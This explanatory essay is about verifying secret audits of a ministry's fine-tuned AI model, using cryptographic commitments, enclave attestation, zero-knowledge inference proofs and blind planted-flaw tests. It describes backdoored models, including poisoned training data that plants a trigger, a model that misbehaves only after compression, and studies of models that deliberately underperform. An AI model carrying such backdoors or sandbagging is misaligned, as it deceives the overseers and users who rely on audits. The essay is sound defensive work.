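Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They could not show that anyone had d, because calculating it from P and Q is practically impossible. Anyone could read the whole specification and still not be able to tell whether it contained a working backdoor. Users could have generated their own points, but products had to use the supplied ones to get US government certification.

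NIST kept the generator in its standard. In 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden alleged that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor, as Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* recounts. NIST told people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers discovered the possible backdoor, but he did not say that the NSA had planted one.

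Such a design is dangerous whatever its original purpose. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator with its own point Q. In 2012 intruders changed Q in Juniper's code, and anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt some of its customers' traffic. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers, asked a panel of experts to investigate how the generator had got into the standard, and published its conclusions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). According to Threatpost, the panel found that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's cryptographers and paid too little attention to outside criticism. In his slides *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014), NIST's John Kelsey conceded that there had been many reasons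 to reject or modify the generator.

The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so the committee could not recommend excluding the NSA. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and involve more outside experts. Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise* quotes the committee's main condition for taking the NSA's advice, that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". NIST also released the emails, presentations and meeting notes behind the standard, and later its agreement with the NSA, all of which are listed on its website. Outsiders could then see how the decision was made, but only after people had used the generator for years.

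### A tester that also spies

An agency with an interest in espionage can still give some good advice. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with help from the NSA, and critics suspected that some unexplained tables in it hid a backdoor. Around 1990, outside researchers published a method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had already known about the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. This weakened the standard, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days.

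The NSA supplied the Dual_EC_DRBG generator for others to use, but companies build the AI models it tests, and nothing published suggests that it can change their weights. Its experience of breaking into networks also makes it well qualified to test a model's hacking skills.

The NSA might keep a weakness it finds in a model for its own use, as it has with ordinary software flaws. There is no public evidence that it has done so with a model, but a foreign ministry that uses the model could not rule it out. A favourable result from the NSA would not reassure the ministry much either, since the agency might have a reason to want the ministry to use the model.

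The advice from 2014 applies almost directly, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing centre, is inside NIST. Its staff would need enough expertise and clearances to repeat the NSA's classified tests, and the right to record any disagreement. Without these, they could not challenge the threshold that the NSA's director helps set under the June order.

Britain had the same conflict of interest at the Huawei centre, since GCHQ also spies and other countries used Huawei's equipment. But the centre sent its findings to the phone companies and to Huawei's engineers, so GCHQ could not easily have kept a flaw secret for its own use. The ministry's contract could likewise require the auditor to send the technical findings to the developer in normal cases.

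### What carries over to a model

The biggest difference between software and a model is that evaluators can check code against a specification. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, did what their formal specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years and was possible because someone could state precisely what each operation should do. Nobody wrote a model's weights line by line, and nobody has specified what each one is for. A requirement such as "summarise reports faithfully" is also too vague to prove, because analysts disagree about which facts belong in a summary.

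The ministry can still test narrower claims, much as a Common Criteria laboratory does. For example, it could swap one government's name for another in 1,000 agreed test reports and require that the share of unflattering facts in the model's summaries change by less than two percentage points. The ministry should write this claim itself, because a developer would be tempted to choose one its model already met. A certificate would show that the model had passed this test but would not establish that it was loyal.

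Matching the inspected model to the running one is easier than it was for Huawei's software. The auditor can inspect the same weights file that the analysts' server loads, so comparing fingerprints is enough to confirm the match, and attestation can confirm which software loads the file. But operators often compress the weights to save memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly after compression. The auditor therefore has to inspect the compressed version, along with any standing instructions, add-on weights or filters that the server uses.

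The link between training data and weights is more like the link between source code and a binary. An auditor who repeated the training and got the same file would know that nobody had added secret data or edited the weights afterwards. But repeating a large model's training would cost far too much. Even with the same data, the result could differ, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding errors build up.

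The ministry's fine-tuning is a much smaller job. If its engineers record the data, the order in which the model processed them, the software and the random settings, an auditor could repeat the work on the same type of chips. With software set to avoid random variation, the original and repeated weights might match exactly. As in Banbury, a match would not show that the inputs were sound, because the 212 reports from LANTERN would produce the same backdoor both times.

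The code around the model is ordinary software, so the usual assurance methods apply to it. An evaluator doesn't need to understand what the weights do to check that the server logs every request, keeps users' documents separate and refuses unapproved weights.

The Huawei centre also showed that an evaluator can learn a lot from poor records. The auditor could pick one released version of the commercial model and ask the developer to list the data, code and settings that produced it. The centre gave Huawei 30 days to deliver source code, which would be a reasonable deadline here too. If the developer could not provide the list, it would have no sound basis for telling the ministry that nobody had tampered with the training.

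## How outsiders can test a secret audit

Outsiders have two reasons to doubt a secret audit that the ministry's model has passed. The auditor may have been unable to find a flaw, or the ministry may not have let the auditor report one. Outsiders can test both to some extent without reading the report if the ministry publishes certain items, most of them before anyone knows the result.

### Fixing the files in advance

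With a commitment, the ministry can prove later that it has not changed a file since a certain day. It joins the file to a long random number s, computes

c = H(s, file)

and publishes c, where H is the same kind of fingerprint function that enclaves use. Nobody can work back from c to the file or find another file that fits it. When the ministry later shows s and the file to a reader, who may be a single cleared inspector, the reader repeats the calculation and compares the results.

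The random number protects short secrets. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word phrases, and one graphics chip can compute more than a billion fingerprints a second. If the ministry published the plain fingerprint of a three-word trigger, an adversary could find the phrase in under 20 minutes.

| What the ministry commits to | When | What an inspector can check later |
|---|---|---|
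| The adapted weights | Before the audit | Whether the auditor examined the model the ministry had named |
| The auditor's tests | Before the auditor runs them | Whether anyone dropped the tests that the model failed |
| The list of training reports | Before the auditor chooses a sample | Whether anyone removed suspicious reports |
| The full audit report | When the auditor signs it | Whether a version released years later is the original |

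For a long list, the ministry can compute a fingerprint of each training report, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one fingerprint remains. It can then show that a given report was among 100,000 on the list by supplying 17 fingerprints, without revealing the other reports.

A dishonest ministry could commit to both a favourable and an unfavourable audit report, then reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, every ministry should put one numbered entry for each audit in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies commitments to all the traffic in and out of a data centre, much like the network taps in Cankaya's design.

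### Results signed by an enclave

A commitment fixes the files but doesn't show that anyone ran the tests. *Attestable Audits* proposes running them in an enclave, which signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test data to the result. The statement goes into a public log. If the operator compresses the model, another signed entry links the compressed file to the original. Each later answer can also carry a signature showing that the audited model produced it, so the ministry's ally could confirm, without seeing the weights, that the model drafted an assessment.

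The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on Amazon enclaves that had no AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Enclaves on AI chips are now much faster, so speed is no longer the main objection.

The need to trust the chip maker is harder to remove, since anyone with a stolen signing key can forge a result. *Attestable Audits* suggests repeating the audit on several makers' enclaves and letting each outsider choose which signature to trust. But every extra enclave receives the secrets, and breaking into one is enough to leak them. The ministry could reasonably accept that risk for a test on unclassified texts, but not for one on intelligence reports.

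Even a genuine signature supports only a narrow claim. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar system for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. An applicant could check which model and scoring rules the agency had used and whether anyone had altered the application or the score. Bicakci stresses that this "does not certify that the model made a good decision". Likewise, a signed score of 98% means little if the auditor's tests were easy. After each audit, the ministry could retire some of the unclassified tests and publish them so that critics could judge how hard they were.

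### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic method that inspired one of the warhead tests, can replace the chip maker's signature with mathematics. The operator proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

which means that the model F, with the committed weights W, gave the answer y to the question x, using a random seed r. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

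By November 2026, such proofs were feasible for models with tens of billions of weights, though Bicakci had still considered them too computationally demanding in April. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a rival system that runs on a single GPU. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used as a baseline.

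| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kilobytes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 megabytes | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 19 megabytes | Yes |

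Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to run it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. That is too slow for proving every answer but practical for an audit. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens for a model about half the size of the ministry's, so proofs for 1,000 test reports of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. But Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are public, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal secret weights.

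Outsiders also need to know what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, although an optional setting checks every token of an answer against a looser standard. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could do just under half the work wrongly and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315.

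Another difficulty is that Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary calculations hard to reproduce exactly. Sable's version chose a different next token from the original Qwen2.5 at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A backdoor might work in one version and not in the other, so the auditor should examine the version in the proof, and the ministry should then use it. This is feasible, since Solberg's whole-number model wrote answers at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when serving 32 requests at once, and was slightly faster when serving one.

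Song's system is designed for someone who knows the question and the visible answer. In the ministry's tests, the question would be a classified report. Unless engineers extended the proof to hide the question too, outsiders could check only the tests on unclassified texts. Interpretability results would need another extension, because Sable and FlashProve prove only answers. A proof could in principle include a probe's score.

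Proofs are also starting to cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge takes 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are partly estimated and include only the operations that the system covers. A complete version could show that the ministry had trained its model only on the reports it had committed to, but not that those reports were sound.

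The simplest proof, which shows what version of a model is running, may be the most useful for now. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants paid it considerable attention. Current methods seem able to provide it, and it would let an auditor or user tell whether earlier test results still apply.

### Open practice and second opinions

Outsiders who can't repeat the audit can still test the auditor's methods on an open model. The ministry could let the auditor publish the software, the practice models and the success rates, and keep only the classified tests secret. Saboteurs could then practise against the published tools, but critics could also find mistakes in them.

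Readers should check whether practice audits were blind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Several techniques, including probes and sparse autoencoders, looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after they knew which models were underperforming. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

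The ministry could also pay for two separate audits. If each team misses a quarter of all flaws, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 6%. The overlap in their findings helps to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, of which 8 are the same. Team B has found two-thirds of A's list, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would then be 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is missing. The ministry can publish these numbers without describing any of the flaws. But if both teams use the same tools, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the estimate of how many are missing will be too low.

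People are more likely to believe an auditor they have chosen. The ministry, the developer and the ally could each nominate a cleared specialist, and the ministry could promise to publish whether each one signed the report. The ally's specialist would have a reason to look for flaws, while the developer's would challenge a false alarm about the original model. The ministry could still weaken this arrangement by refusing clearance to every awkward candidate. A rule could limit it to two refusals, just as lawyers in some courts may reject a few jurors without giving a reason.

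### Planting flaws to test the auditors

A blind test can show how often the auditors are right, which one verdict on one model can't. Someone the ministry doesn't control, such as the ally's specialist, makes 40 copies of the ministry's model in the secure room. The specialist plants a different flaw in each of 20 copies, gives the other 20 some harmless extra training and commits to a list of which is which. The auditors then examine all 40 without the list and, for each copy, either describe the flaw or write "none".

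The test needs clean copies, because without them auditors who called every model flawed would get a perfect score. The auditors should know that some copies may be clean. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used such a test with an AI auditor, telling it that the model might have one hidden behaviour or none and asking for a description without offering a list of possibilities.

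Suppose the auditors find all 20 planted flaws. If their true detection rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰, which is below 5% whenever p is less than

0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If the auditors find all 20 flaws, the test supports a detection rate of at least 86% at 95% confidence. If they miss one, the figure falls to 78%. They would have to find 59 out of 59 to support a rate of at least 95%. If they raise no false alarms on the 20 clean copies, the test supports a false alarm rate of at most 14%.

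These figures apply only to flaws like those the specialist planted. Finding 20 trigger phrases is no evidence that the auditors could find a hidden loyalty. If the specialist plants five flaws of each of four types, finding all five of one type supports a detection rate of only 55% for that type. Real saboteurs may also hide their work better than someone who has a week to plant 20 flaws. To encourage the specialist to hide the flaws well, the ministry could pay a bonus for each one the auditors miss.

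If the ministry's model already has a flaw, all 40 copies will inherit it. Auditors who describe the same strange behaviour in every copy may therefore have found a real problem, and their answers should not count as false alarms until someone has checked.

The test can also make it harder for the ministry to suppress a finding. The specialist adds the unaltered model as a 41st copy under a random number, and the auditors commit to all 41 verdicts before anyone opens the list. Once the list is open, the ministry can't change the verdict on its own model without contradicting the commitment. It can still refuse to release the verdict, but outsiders will notice if it does.

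Such tests take a lot of work. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answers, so the specialist would need new flaws each time. AI agents can start afresh as often as needed, but in December 2025 *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* still judged that humans were better at detection.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the ministry's model has a flaw. Suppose also that the auditor detects 75% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. The 75% detection rate is generous, since the best tools in *AuditBench* did worse.

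Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have a flaw, and 50 of those pass the audit. The other 800 are sound, and 720 of them pass. So 50 of the 770 models that pass have a flaw, which means a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 6%.

Suppose the outsider also thinks there is a 50% chance that the published report would say "clean" whatever the auditor found. Of the 200 flawed models, 100 would pass automatically and another 25 because the auditor missed the flaw. Of the 800 sound models, 760 would pass. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is now 125 in 885, or about 14%.

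In general, if π is the chance of a flaw before the audit, d the detection rate, a the false alarm rate and q the chance that the report would be clean regardless, then

P(flaw | clean) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)n)

where m = q + (1 − q)(1 − d) is the chance that a flawed model passes, and n = q + (1 − q)(1 − a) is the chance that a sound one does.

| Detection rate | Chance that the report would be clean regardless | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
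|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 6% |
| 75% | 10% | 8% |
| 75% | 50% | 14% |
| 95% | 50% | 12% |
| 95% | 0% | 1% |

Raising the detection rate from 75% to 95% lowers this sceptical outsider's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 14% to 12%. Proof that the ministry would not suppress a finding would lower the estimate to 6%, even with the weaker tools. A ministry that mainly wants to convince such people should therefore fund the auditor's independence before better probes.

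An adverse report, by contrast, raises the chance of a flaw to 65% whether or not the outsider suspects a whitewash, because an auditor who always reported "clean" would never produce one. This is one reason the critical reports on Huawei were credible. Outsiders can also lower their estimate of q for an auditor that has published adverse findings before, although that auditor might still hide something worse. The argument fails if the ministry might want an adverse result, for example because it is in a dispute with the developer.

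### The ministry's audit on a scale of four levels

Few outsiders will do such calculations, and a short label for how much the auditor checked would help most of them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. For the ministry's model, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the auditors would do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
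|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Question the model for a few weeks and largely accept what the ministry and developer tell them | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with some of the internals, samples of the training data and interviews, and confirm that analysts use the audited model | Sophisticated fraud, or training that nobody disclosed | $1 million or more |
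| AAL-3, high | Work for years with all the weights and training data, and monitor every change | Sabotaged monitoring or hardware, or several parties working together | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Use several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections and tests of hardware samples | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The audit in the secure room doesn't fit any of these levels neatly. Its full access to the adapted weights and the intelligence reports matches AAL-3, but AAL-3 also requires auditors who stay for years and aren't paid by the organisation they audit. The ministry's auditor has a short contract paid for by the ministry, and relies on the developer's word about the original training data. An oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

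The ministry should therefore publish two labels. Its own fine-tuning might qualify for AAL-2 if the audit lasted several months. The commercial model underneath would qualify for AAL-1, unless outside auditors had examined it more thoroughly. A single label of AAL-3 based on access to the weights would mislead people.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind a finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If the ministry retrained its model on new reports, the label would lapse until somebody checked the new version.

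A rival government would probably demand AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade". They expect such audits to need government involvement and perhaps security clearances. In the ministry's case, the government is also under audit, so at least one team would have to come from another country. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They called both dates uncertain.

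### Whether anything can replace publication

Some critics would reject all these substitutes. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read it, criticised it and used it. DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open mathematical problems. They were writing about mathematics, but a sceptic could argue that a secret audit also needs critical readers, because a proof or signature can show that a calculation took place but not that it was the right one.

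The Clipper chip case supports the sceptics. The cleared experts honestly reported what they did, so no commitment or zero-knowledge proof would have exposed the flaw that they missed and an outsider found.

But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a flaw. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, which let attackers read passwords from web servers, was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Brundage and colleagues add that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Investors, for example, rely on financial auditors who see records that the public doesn't. The ministry's full report contains a trigger phrase and points to an intelligence source, so publishing it immediately isn't realistic.

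The sceptics' argument is strongest against keeping the method secret. The ministry has little reason to hide the exact claim it tested, the general types of planted flaws or the auditors' scores, and critics need all of these to judge whether the auditors tested the right things. For the rest, the ministry can publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report now and set a date for releasing the report, perhaps in ten years. Readers could then check that the released report was the original, and auditors would have a reason to be careful because they would expect outsiders to read their work.
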